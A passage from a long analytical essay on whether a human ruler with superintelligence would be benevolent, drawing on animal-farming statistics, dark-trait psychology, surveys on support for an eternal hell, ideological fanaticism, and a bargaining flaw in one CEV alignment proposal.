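Ordinary people already have almost complete power over other animals. Hens can't vote, strike or revolt, and a farmer has no reason to care what they think of him. Many of these animals can suffer, and people have mostly used their power over them to get cheap food. Critics of amplified human values infer that a human with as much power over everyone else might do something similar.

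Almost everyone takes part in the treatment of animals, including the people who return lost wallets. This makes it harder to dismiss than the evidence from dictators, where one could object that only unusual people become dictators.

### How many animals people kill

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, compiles from United Nations data. The number of fish killed is much less certain because governments record fish by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, Mood and Brooke (2024) divided the recorded catch of each species by the typical weight of one fish. The project Fishcount has made similar estimates for farmed fish.

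| | Killed in a year | For each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 87.9 billion | 11 |
| Farmed fish (2022) | 86–180 billion | 11–23 |
| Wild-caught fish (2000–2019 average) | 1,100–2,200 billion | 140–280 |

The last row leaves out illegal catches and fish that crews throw back dead. Crews don't stun most wild fish before killing them, and Mood and Brooke think the fish's welfare is generally very poor.

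Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74% of farmed land animals live in intensive farms, or 94% of all farmed animals if fish are included. In the United States, the share is 99%. The global figures are rough. Anthis and Anthis, who published them in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, warn that they relied on an older source with unclear methods. If the figures are right, about 23 billion land animals are in factory farms at any moment, nearly three for every human.

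The number of animals killed for food is still rising. Slaughter of land animals grew by 1.85% in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population. Mood, Lara and colleagues found a ninefold increase in farmed fish between 1990 and 2019 (*Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, 2023). In *Meat*, its projections for 2026 to 2035, the OECD expects world meat consumption to grow by 12%, but expects consumption per person to grow less than half as fast as in the previous decade.

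Poultry accounts for about two-thirds of the extra meat. At roughly 2 kg a bird, the projected 29 million extra tonnes of poultry means about 14.5 billion more birds a year. The 6 million extra tonnes of beef, at roughly 250 kg an animal, means about 24 million more cattle. Because chickens are so much smaller than cattle, someone who replaces beef with chicken to protect their heart or the climate causes many more animals to live and die on farms.

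### How people square it with their consciences

Most people who eat meat also dislike hurting animals, which psychologists call the *meat paradox*. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals*, had 108 people eat either dried beef or dried nuts, then asked about their concern for animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. In later experiments, Bastian and colleagues found that people who expected they were about to eat meat attributed less of a mind to the animal.

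People who cared nothing for animals would not need to do this. So the studies are evidence that people do care, and that their concern gives way to appetite without their noticing. Ignorance of how their food is produced makes this easier. *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (Sentience Institute, 2019) cites a poll in which 75% of American adults believed they usually bought humane products, which can't be true of more than a few of them.

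Whether people's treatment of animals predicts how they would treat other people depends partly on whether their attitudes toward the two go together. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, measured *speciesism*, the tendency to give a being less moral weight merely because of its species. People who scored high on it also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and the belief that some groups should rank above others. However, these are correlations between questionnaire scores, and many people who eat chicken every day treat their neighbours well.

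Speciesism also seems to be partly learned. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked people whom to save in an emergency. Almost all adults would save one human over a hundred dogs, while children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human. Children may know less about what a human life involves. But if people learn to rank humans so far above animals as they grow up, a ruler's disregard for the weak could come from his upbringing as much as from human nature, and a different upbringing might have prevented it.

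### What people say and how they vote

In several American surveys, 39–43% of people said they supported banning slaughterhouses. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* tested this support by giving 700 Americans arguments for and against a ban and asking for their reasons, and found that 7.9% supported it. Many people in the earlier surveys had presumably taken "slaughterhouse" to mean a place where people mistreat animals, and wanted to end the mistreatment but not the supply of meat.

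A ban on factory farming, which would still leave people some meat, has more support. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that 56% of British respondents and 45% of Americans supported one. People who knew more about standard practices opposed them more strongly, although they may have learned about them because they already cared.

Ballots are a better test than surveys because the result can cost voters something.

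| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | More space for hens, breeding pigs and calves | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End intensive farming within 25 years, and apply the standard to imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's one slaughterhouse | about 35% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban the sale of new fur products | about 42% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Ban large intensive farms | 15% |
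| Berkeley, 2024 | Ban intensive farms | about 60% |

The Denver figures come from the early count in Axios' *Election results* (2024), and the Sonoma figure from the campaign group In Defense of Animals. Berkeley had no intensive farms to close, whereas Sonoma is a farming area. According to the news site Sentient Media, opponents of the Sonoma ban raised almost $2 million, and many voters were unsure which farms it covered.

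California's voters accepted higher prices for eggs and pork so that animals could have more room, which was a real kindness to creatures with no power over them. But most voters rejected proposals that would have closed farms or forced a whole country to change how it eats. Some of them may have been thinking of their neighbours' jobs. The wish for cheap food can't explain every result, though, because voters also rejected a ban on fur, and Colorado voters rejected a ban on trophy hunting of mountain lions, bobcats and lynx, with 45.5% in favour.

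Nobody has yet won a vote for anything close to abolition. A 2026 Oregon initiative would have outlawed hunting, fishing, livestock breeding and lethal mousetraps, but it had too few valid signatures to make the ballot (VanderHart, *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot*, 2026). Its chief backer had already conceded that current voters would reject it (OPB, *Push to ban Oregon hunting, fishing*, 2026). He called it part of a campaign lasting generations.

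### Whether people grow kinder to animals as they grow richer

Optimists can point out that the strictest farm welfare laws are in rich places such as California and the European Union. People who worry about feeding their children have little attention to spare for hens. On this view, a ruler with limitless wealth would be even kinder.

People also eat more meat when they can afford it. Mishra (2025) reports on an earlier United Nations and OECD forecast that people in lower middle-income countries will eat 24% more meat, fish and dairy by 2034, compared with 6% more worldwide. The OECD lists concern for animals among the reasons consumption is levelling off in rich countries, along with ageing populations, high prices and health worries. Rich people have therefore passed better laws while eating far more animals than poor people do.

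The laws are also easy to suspend. When bird flu drove up egg prices in early 2025, Nevada lifted its ban on eggs from caged hens for 120 days. That July the federal government sued California over its egg rules, blaming them for high prices, and members of Congress introduced the Save Our Bacon Act to stop states from setting standards for livestock raised elsewhere. The European Commission had promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose phasing out cages, but it missed the deadline.

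All this is consistent with a weak but real concern for animals that gives way when prices rise. An absolute ruler would never find eggs too expensive, so his concern would have to outweigh only his other tastes.

### Whether cheap substitutes would free the animals

Few people want chickens to suffer. They want to eat chicken, and the suffering is a by-product of producing it cheaply. The argument goes that factory farming would disappear if a substitute tasted the same and cost less, even if people became no kinder.

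History gives this some support. Engines replaced most working horses without anyone having to persuade cart drivers to give them up. But technology can also make an animal cheaper to exploit. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, yet whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth, because engines and explosive harpoons had made whales easier to catch and manufacturers had found new uses for the oil, including margarine.

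Some people also object to meat substitutes themselves. Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughter, was hardly on sale anywhere when Italy banned it in 2023. By the end of 2025, seven American states had banned it too, two of them temporarily. These bans protect farmers from competition, and a ruler of the world would not need to please farmers. But some supporters simply dislike the idea of meat from a factory, and a ruler might dislike it too.

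Price also matters less to people as they get richer, which weakens the argument in the case it is supposed to cover. Suppose the money a diner saves by buying the substitute is worth 2 units of satisfaction to him, knowing that his steak came from a real cow is worth 1, and his concern for the cow is worth 0.1. He buys the substitute, because 2 + 0.1 is more than 1. If he becomes a million times richer, and each doubling of his spending adds the same satisfaction, as in the earlier model of giving, the saving is worth only 0.000002 to him. He then goes back to the real cow, because 0.000002 + 0.1 is less than 1.

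He could at least give the cow an excellent life and a painless death without giving up anything he would notice. Even a concern of 0.1 would be enough, provided he thought about it. Such a person is most dangerous to animals whose suffering is inseparable from what he enjoys, as in bullfighting or hunting with hounds.

### The cow with no mind

Habryka makes a more ambitious argument in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. Some people fear that a powerful human might accidentally recreate something like factory farming across the cosmos. Habryka replies that anything optimised hard enough for one purpose loses whatever doesn't serve that purpose. A cow has a brain because her ancestors had to find food and escape wolves. The ideal cow for producing meat wouldn't need to do either, so it would be a mass of fat and muscle cells, or more likely something resembling a manufacturing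 plant. Suffering also evolved for a reason, and a mind built from scratch for another purpose wouldn't inherit it.

For decades, chicken breeding has been a small test of how people use power over the weak. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compared old and new breeds raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kg and the 2005 birds about 4.2 kg. Modern chickens' legs often can't cope with this growth. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) assessed 51,000 British meat chickens at an average age of 40 days and found that about 28% walked poorly.

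This suggests that partial optimisation can be worse for the animal than none. Habryka could still be right, because he is describing the end of the process, while breeders have to work with the animal they already have. With a superintelligence, the stage of partial optimisation might last only weeks, if the ruler wanted meat and didn't mind how he got it.

Habryka also argues that even if the best process for some purpose did involve suffering, a ruler would need only a tiny amount of concern to choose a slightly less efficient process without it, and he doubts that anyone with an intact mind has none. A commenter objected that this works only if the ruler gives up almost nothing by choosing the alternative and has no other motive against it. The commenter was less afraid of sadists than of rulers who remain indifferent to some group of beings, as most people are now.

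### Wild animals

The same commenter gave an example that doesn't involve efficiency. Someone who loves authentic wilderness but cares little or not at all about the animals in it could fill planets with wilderness and cause immense suffering forever. The argument about the optimised cow doesn't apply here, because an optimised wilderness would no longer be wild.

How bad this would be depends on what life is like for small animals. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs in a lifetime and the population stays the same size, then on average all but two of the offspring die before replacing their parents. Many die as eggs and presumably feel nothing. The rest starve or get eaten, and if even a few of them can suffer, short and painful lives may be much more common in nature than long and pleasant ones.

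Hardly anyone regards the suffering of wild animals as a problem for humans to solve. This is partly sensible caution, since nobody knows how to help trillions of fish without wrecking the sea they live in. But if a superintelligence found a way, a ruler who still left nature alone would be choosing to preserve the scenery rather than help the animals, and many gentle people would probably do the same.

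Habryka thinks a large amount of happiness could outweigh such suffering. He asked the commenter to imagine a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, and he suspected the real proportions would be even better. The commenter answered that a long torture may not be the sum of many short ones, and that one being's happiness may not make up for another's agony. Whoever is right, suffering makes up a far larger share of life on Earth today than in Habryka's example. If people took their present habits to other planets, factory-farmed animals would outnumber people there too.

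### Minds that people might manufacture

Future digital minds could be in much the same position as farm animals. Their owners could copy, edit, pause or delete them at will. They would do useful work, and nobody would be sure whether they felt anything. In the experiments on meat, people who were about to eat an animal credited it with less of a mind, which suggests that owners would do the same with digital minds. An owner who depended on a billion digital workers would have a much larger stake than a meat eater in believing that they felt nothing.

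Suppose there were a trillion such workers and a 1% chance that all of them suffered. The expected number of sufferers would be ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. An owner might still find it easy to dismiss a 1% chance.

Habryka expects the optimised cow to have a digital equivalent, a program so well fitted to its job that it has no capacity for suffering. That is plausible for a program that plans delivery routes, but less so if the cheapest way to get a versatile worker is to copy a human brain, because the copy would inherit everything that evolved in the brain, including the capacity to suffer. The expectation also fails when the owner wants a mind for its own sake, for example as a friend or an admirer. Habryka thinks an ideal admirer would have little capacity for suffering left. But some owners would want admiration only from someone who was free to withhold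 it, and such a mind could presumably be unhappy.

Unlike chickens, digital minds could tell people if something was wrong, unless their makers had trained them to say that everything was fine.

### Why a ruler might treat people better than chickens

Animals can't explain what they want, make promises or offer anything in return for better treatment, and most people find it hard to read distress in a fish. People sympathize most easily with human faces and voices. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, so people can also sympathize with animals they live with, but a broiler chicken in a shed with 20,000 others gets no sympathy. A ruler, by contrast, would be able to understand everyone he ruled, would have grown up among people, and would probably love a few of them.

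He would also have no reason to farm them. When machines do all the work, humans have no use as labour or food, so their position would be closer to that of wild animals than chickens. This is only partly reassuring. People protect some wild animals in parks and pay to see them. But they have taken so much land for themselves and their livestock that wild mammals now make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals, though few people meant any harm to the animals that used to live there.

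Children usually have parents to defend them, so a harder test is how people treat humans who can't speak for themselves and live out of their families' sight. New York's Willowbrook State School housed thousands of disabled children and adults, many of them naked and filthy in overcrowded conditions. In 1972 a television reporter filmed the wards. The public was horrified, parents sued, and the state eventually closed the institution. Campaigners have released film from inside farms and slaughterhouses for decades, but the number of animals in them has kept rising.

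When most people see helpless humans, they do feel something for them that they don't feel for chickens. But the officials in charge of Willowbrook had known about the conditions there for years, and they acted because of pressure from viewers, voters and a court. An absolute ruler wouldn't face that pressure, so he would act only if the film moved him personally.

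## Cruelty and malevolent personality as a risk in amplified human values

A ruler who enjoyed watching the film from Willowbrook might build more such wards, while an indifferent one would leave the existing wards as they were. Deliberate cruelty is the main reason some people would prefer an empty universe to one under human rule. Davidson is also suspicious of human rulers because they might be cruel, whereas he thinks an AI with alien goals would have no motive for spite.

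Someone can hold this view without thinking that most people are cruel. Suppose a decent ruler's future is worth 1, a cruel ruler's future is worth −*k*, and a share *p* of possible rulers are cruel. The average future is then worth:

(1 − *p*) − *pk*

This falls below zero, the value of an empty universe, once *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If the cruel future is four times as bad as the decent one is good, that happens when more than 20% of possible rulers are cruel. The threshold drops to about 9% if the cruel future is ten times as bad, and to about 1% if it is a hundred times as bad.

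The same calculation applies to a single ruler. If he spent 0.1% of his resources on torturing his enemies and the rest on happy lives, his future would still be better than nothing unless the torture was more than 999 times as bad, per unit of resources, as the happiness was good. This fits Habryka's point that a ruler who tortured only his existing enemies could still do more good than harm.

### People who would stay cruel

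In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that Putin isn't a very unusual person, so if nearly everyone would become kind once they were secure, Putin probably would too. A reply posted three weeks later, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, accepts this reasoning but rejects the assumption that nearly everyone would become kind.

The reply sorts people by what they would do with godlike knowledge and complete control over their own minds. "CEV-nice" people might commit some atrocities at first, but would become benevolent once they realised that nobody could threaten them. "CEV-monsters" would keep hurting others even when it served no purpose. "CEV-insane" people would destroy everything worth having, even for themselves. One might believe that death gives life meaning and make everyone mortal forever. Another might decide that life is suffering and end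 it, and a third might botch an edit to his own mind.

The reply gives no data for its guess that between 5% and 50% of people are monsters. If the guess is right, Putin being ordinary is no comfort. One commenter thought the guess confused people who want revenge on particular enemies with people who want suffering on a scale that grows with the population. The commenter put the second group below 5%, arguing that the world would otherwise look very different. The state of the world is only weak evidence for this, since hardly anyone has had the power to act on such a wish.

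According to the reply, the outcome may also depend on the order in which a person changes. If Hitler learned economics and sociology first, he might realise that Jews hadn't caused the problems he blamed on them, but if he first gained control over his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent for fear of becoming more like the people he hated. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's procedure should consider every possible order and count any differences between the results as spread. That might stop an AI from acting on an arbitrary result, but a living ruler would change in only one order.

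### What dark traits are

Psychologists use the term *dark traits* for personality traits that involve a readiness to harm others for one's own ends. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists four, known as the "dark tetrad": narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation of others), psychopathy (little empathy or remorse), and sadism (enjoyment of other people's pain).

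In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler gave questionnaires on nine such traits, including egoism and spitefulness, to more than 2,500 people. Those who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others, and a single factor, which the researchers called *D*, explained much of the overlap. They define *D* as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so.

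This definition covers two kinds of people who might rule very differently. Someone who harms others to get what he wants would have little reason to do so once he had everything he wanted, but someone who enjoys harming others would still have a reason to do it. We can't tell from a high *D* score which kind a person is.

Estimates of how many people are psychopaths have a similar problem. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled fifteen studies in 2021 and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but the figure fell to 1.2% when they counted only studies that used the standard clinical checklist. The estimates differ partly because psychopathy is a matter of degree and tests have different cutoffs. Many psychopaths may also be indifferent to others rather than cruel. An indifferent ruler could still be terrible for people alive today, but would not want to create suffering on a galactic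 scale.

Experiments on *everyday sadism* come closer to the motive that matters. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked students to choose between four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning toilets, or putting a hand in ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and the killer had to drop them into a modified coffee grinder, where a hidden barrier kept them safe. About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and this group had the highest average sadism score.

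In a second experiment, the students could blast an opponent with loud noise, and the opponent never retaliated. People with several of the dark traits blasted the opponent more when it was easy. When they had to complete a boring task before each blast, only the sadists were willing to do it. Their opponent was a stranger who hadn't harmed them, and perfect security wouldn't remove their motive. Still, the harm was only a few blasts of noise, and some students in the first experiment may have chosen the bugs because they hated cleaning toilets.

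Sadism may also be less satisfying than sadists expect. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian found in 2019 that sadistic people enjoyed hurting others at the time but felt worse afterwards. A commenter on Habryka's essay distinguished between things people want only as long as they feel good, like watching a film, and things they want anyway, like looking after their children. He guessed that lording power over others is the first kind. If so, sadists might give up cruelty once they noticed that it made them feel worse. But they could also have a superintelligence remove the bad feeling and carry on.

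Dark traits vary with where people live. Zettler and colleagues (2025) compared the *D* scores of about 1.8 million people in 183 countries with earlier records of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence. Average scores were somewhat higher where these had been worse about twenty years before. The participants had chosen to take a personality test online, and the study can't prove what caused the difference. But if bad conditions do make people more callous, a ruler from a violent and corrupt country would, on average, be more callous than one from elsewhere, even apart from how he rose to power.

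### How strongly the climb to power selects for cruelty

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They argue that such people often rise to power and could do far more damage with advanced technology. They therefore look for ways to reduce these people's influence, including better tests for the traits.

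How much rulers differ from the average person in cruelty depends on how strongly cruelty correlates with whatever it takes to gain power. Suppose both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them, and one person in a million reaches the top. Those who do are on average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in whatever it takes to gain power, so their average cruelty is 4.95*r* standard deviations above the mean. The table also gives the chance that a ruler is among the cruellest 1% or 5% of people.

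| *r* | Average ruler's percentile for cruelty | Chance of being in the cruellest 1% | Chance of being in the cruellest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 69th | 3% | 12% |
| 0.26 | 90th | 14% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 93rd | 19% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 99th | 57% | 83% |

Habryka's guess that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil fits a correlation of about 0.26 between cruelty and success in gaining power. That correlation also fits his claim that struggles for power select mostly for competence, since cruelty would account for only about 7% (0.26²) of the variation in success. But when only one person in a million succeeds, even this weak correlation makes a ruler about fourteen times as likely as the average person to be in the cruellest 1%.

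Habryka put the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3%. He thinks most reports of this trait in foreign leaders trace back to propaganda. If we put that taste at the far end of the same scale, his two guesses together imply that only about one person in a thousand has it. A commenter on the reply to Habryka was more worried. He guessed that sadism outweighs empathy in about 1% of people, but in about 10% of those who might become a "god-emperor". That increase would require a correlation of about 0.22.

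The correlation seems to be small in ordinary workplaces. A 2019 review by Landay, Harms and Credé found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, which would put the average ruler at the 64th percentile for those tendencies. Grijalva and colleagues found about 0.16 for narcissism, but this seemed to be because narcissists are outgoing. Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities, then measured how much power they had at work about fourteen years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. They were more willing to intimidate people, but their poor relationships cancelled out the advantage.

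Commenters on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* had a similar argument without the data. The post reasons that anyone climbing to power will often have to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity, so kind people fall behind. One commenter replied that this confuses being willing to hurt people with enjoying it. Baseball players have to run, but people who love running aren't necessarily the best players. Someone who wants his opponents to suffer will waste resources on hurting them and get a reputation that makes others unwilling to work with him. But the commenter agreed that sadists might be common among the powerful because they seek out positions that let them be cruel.

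Evidence from offices may apply poorly to dictatorships, because someone who seizes a country can imprison the people he has offended, while a bully at work can lose his allies or his job. Experts who rate political leaders score autocrats higher on dark traits, but the bias against enemies that Habryka describes could distort these ratings. No one knows whether a correlation found among ordinary managers also holds for the most powerful person in a million. A correlation between 0 and 0.3 seems reasonable, which leaves a wide range of possible risks.

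How people take power also affects how likely they are to be malevolent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that malevolent people and fanatics are more likely than others to attempt a violent takeover and may be better at carrying one out. AI could reduce their share among plotters by making coups possible with little bloodshed, which would attract a wider range of people.

### Who would build hell

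The same essay reports a survey of how many people want others to suffer forever. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They asked whether people should create hell to punish evildoers if it didn't already exist, and presented two similar statements. They also asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what proportion of humanity deserved to suffer it forever.

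The researchers counted only people who answered consistently, meaning that they agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" from eleven possible durations, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this fate.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, people should create one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| There should be a system for inflicting unbearable pain forever on those who deserve it | 8–11% | 19–24% |
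| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures cover the 1,084 people who passed the researchers' checks. They had to pass two attention tests, say they had answered honestly, and give a believable age. The researchers also asked what share of humanity deserved an extremely happy life, and excluded anyone whose answers for happiness and eternal pain added up to more than 110%.

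Many of these people may have been careless or joking. Polls that ask about bizarre ideas usually find some people who agree with them. In 2013, for example, 4% of Americans polled by Public Policy Polling said that lizard people control society. Critics found it suspicious that countries as different as Britain and Pakistan had such similar results.

The survey's authors answered that someone clicking at random would rarely give the required set of answers. A rough calculation supports them. Three of the seven possible responses to the statement count as agreement, one of the eleven durations is "Forever", and nearly every position on the last scale is at least 1%. The chance of meeting all three conditions at random is therefore about:

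3/7 × 1/11 × 0.99 ≈ 4%

If everyone had clicked at random, the result would have been lower than any figure in the table. The authors report that the results hardly changed when they removed all the attention checks. Support was slightly lower in a stricter sample of 748 people, whose written answers also had to show that they were taking the survey seriously.

This is good evidence against random clicking, but not against joking, since a joker could choose the cruellest answer each time. It also doesn't rule out that some people read quickly and took each question to mean "Are you against evil?" The essay acknowledges this risk and warns that the Pakistani data are especially unreliable, because only 13% of respondents there passed the checks. In that sample, 25% wanted to create hell and make the pain last forever, but fewer than half of those people said even 1% of humanity deserved it.

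Support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism, and slightly more strongly with agreement with several statements that measure fanaticism. People who were joking would probably have given shocking answers to those questions too, so the correlations are only modest evidence that the answers were sincere. The correlation with sadism also suggests that sadism explains only a small part of the support. Religion doesn't explain all of it either, since most people in China aren't religious.

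If even half of these answers are sincere, millions of people would approve of a future with something terrible in it. That future could be worse than an empty universe, depending on how many people they would punish. If a ruler tormented 1% of everyone who ever lived and made the rest happy, the future would be worse than an empty one only if each tormented life was more than 99 times as bad as a happy life was good. A quarter of the respondents thought that at least 7% of people deserved eternal pain. At 7%, a factor of about 13 would be enough, and unbearable pain without end could easily be that bad.

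People can support a punishment in a survey but be unwilling to carry it out. A superintelligence could greatly narrow this gap because, according to the essay, enacting a wish could become as quick and abstract as answering a question about it.

### Conviction without a dark personality

The wish to see wrongdoers suffer isn't a dark trait in itself. Most people are at least partly *retributivists*, who believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if it does no further good. A commenter on the reply to Habryka objected to calling people monsters for valuing justice. The reply's author agreed that proportionate punishment is fair, but thought that torturing someone forever for having the wrong religion would be monstrous, however just it seemed to the punisher.

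Ordinary retributivists want to punish a small number of people for a limited time. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics can want to punish any number of people for any length of time. The essay defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. People are most dangerous when they have all three. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, had strong moral convictions, but he was open to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence.

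Fanatics can be unselfish, and some have died for their cause, which a typical psychopath would not want to do. The leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strong dark traits, but many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. If such a movement gained control of a superintelligence, a follower who was kind to his family and friends could torment outsiders because he thought it was right.

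*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, and says that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities. These figures depend on many debatable choices about what to include and how to classify it. They exclude accidental famines and pandemics because the essay is about what people do when they intend harm. A critic replied in a comment that mainstream ideologies can be deadly too, citing the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, where killers with Western encouragement murdered between 500,000 and a million people.

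This history is a problem for Habryka's view that rulers do harm mainly to stay in power. Hitler set out his racial theories and argued for violence in *Mein Kampf*, years before he had a position to defend. Murdering millions of people who posed no threat to him didn't make his rule safer. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were also all very good at winning power, which counts against Habryka's doubt that a mind broken enough to want large-scale torture could survive in a highly competitive position. The essay suggests that fanatics win power by thinking realistically about weapons and strategy while shielding their ideology from evidence.

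*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a guess of between 500 million and a billion fanatics, or roughly 6–12% of humanity. The guess is based mostly on surveys about support for ideological violence, many of them ten to twenty years old, and it depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic. Most of these people presumably don't want to create hell. In a comment on the essay, one of its authors distinguished fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want to rule but have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and might be open to compromise.

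Fanatics are hard cases for extrapolated volition because they may wish they were more devout and less tempted by mercy. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, wanted to stop hating, so the procedure could help him do so. Althaus adds in *David Althaus's Shortform* that some people might regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and use an AI to make the world fit those beliefs instead.

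A believer who learned that their religion was false might still want there to be a hell. Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on Habryka's essay that a believer's picture of a just world can come to include people suffering in hell, whether or not God exists. Another commenter pointed out that a ruler with a superintelligence would in effect be a god, and if he had always believed that a god may send people to hell, he could conclude that doing so was now his role.

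### How cruelty gains bargaining power

*many individual cevs are probably quite bad* suggests that combining many people's wishes would be safer than relying on one person's. Kind people in the group would want good lives for everyone, and callous people might not object as long as they got what they wanted. This works if the callous people are merely indifferent to others, but Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in one version of CEV that could give people who actively want to hurt others far more than their share.

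That version borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it for a single person unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If they can't agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides. This is fairly safe for ethical theories, because hardly any theory requires making others suffer. But among billions of people, some want others to suffer, and everyone else will make concessions to avoid the risk that one of those people is chosen to decide.

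In the earlier example, 1% of people could demand everything because their hell was 100 times as bad as heaven was good. If it is *k* times as bad, the majority can expect 0.99 − 0.01*k* when talks fail, so they will accept any deal that gives them a larger share of heaven than that. The minority can therefore demand up to 0.01(1 + *k*) of all resources.

| How bad the minority's hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Largest share the 1% can demand |
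|---|---|
| Worth nothing, but not painful | 1% |
| 10 times as bad | 11% |
| 50 times as bad | 51% |
| 99 times as bad or worse | 100% |

A minority of 1% would get only its fair share if it were purely selfish, and any power it has beyond that comes from how much its members want to hurt people. People couldn't gain this extra power by pretending to be cruel, because the AI would know what they really wanted.

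Cruel people could also turn their victims against one another. In one of Cederborg's examples, fanatics offer to spare any heretic who converts and votes to let the AI torment the rest. Each heretic willing to convert has a strong reason to accept.

Nobody noticed this flaw for years, although the proposal was well known among people who work on AI goals. Yudkowsky has since agreed that the flaw rules out a random dictator as the fallback when talks fail. A fallback that leaves everyone safe would remove the threat, but *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that any AI that does what a group wants has a deeper problem. Such an AI acts on preferences about each person, who may have no real say in which ones it adopts.

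Cederborg has suggested that an AI should count other people's wishes about someone only if those wishes come from concern for that person's welfare or if that person approves of them. This would remove the fanatics' leverage over the heretics. It wouldn't fully protect Ben, because Ann wants to put him in the bliss machine out of concern for his welfare.

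## Whether time to reflect would bring people to better values

Ann might change her mind about the bliss machine if she thought about it long enough. Optimists about amplified values expect people to give up many bad ideas this way. Habryka, for instance, accepts that a ruler may start out domineering, but counts on long reflection to weaken the habit.

This hope depends on three claims: that people with unlimited time would choose to reflect, that reflection would bring their values closer together, and that they would act on their conclusions. Any of these could be false of Ann. She might never reconsider, or she might reconsider for a thousand years and become more certain than ever about bliss. Or she might come to agree with Ben but still keep the machine running because she likes it.

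### Choosing to reflect

Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to help the poor and believes this is best, but doesn't care what is best in general, so he would carry on even if he learned that something else mattered more. Another wants to do whatever is best, and helps the poor because that is her current guess. Only she has a reason to keep asking whether her guess is right. Forethought thinks people today mostly want more of the things they like, including their own power, and rarely behave as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and keen to learn.

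People can also limit what they reflect on. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. A ruler could likewise tell his superintelligence to work out what his religion implies without questioning the religion itself. He would end up with a more consistent version of what he already believed, which would be worse if his beliefs were fanatical and he had previously held them only half-heartedly.

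Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the vast majority of people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to improve their values by reflection. A superintelligence might be able to supply both, but getting people interested would be harder. Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that most people don't care about working out norms through careful reasoning and play status games instead. An absolute ruler has already won the status game, which might free him to think about something else or leave him with no reason to think about morality at all.

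Plenty of time helps less than one might expect. Over ten thousand years, a ruler would have many chances to become curious about his own values, but if he ever made them permanent, later curiosity could not change them.

### Whether reflection brings people together

People who do reflect might still end up with very different values. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. If two paths differ by 10 degrees, the walkers will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because hardly anyone has taken their reflection very far.

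Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who came to agree under pressure might not keep the shared view once nobody could push them.

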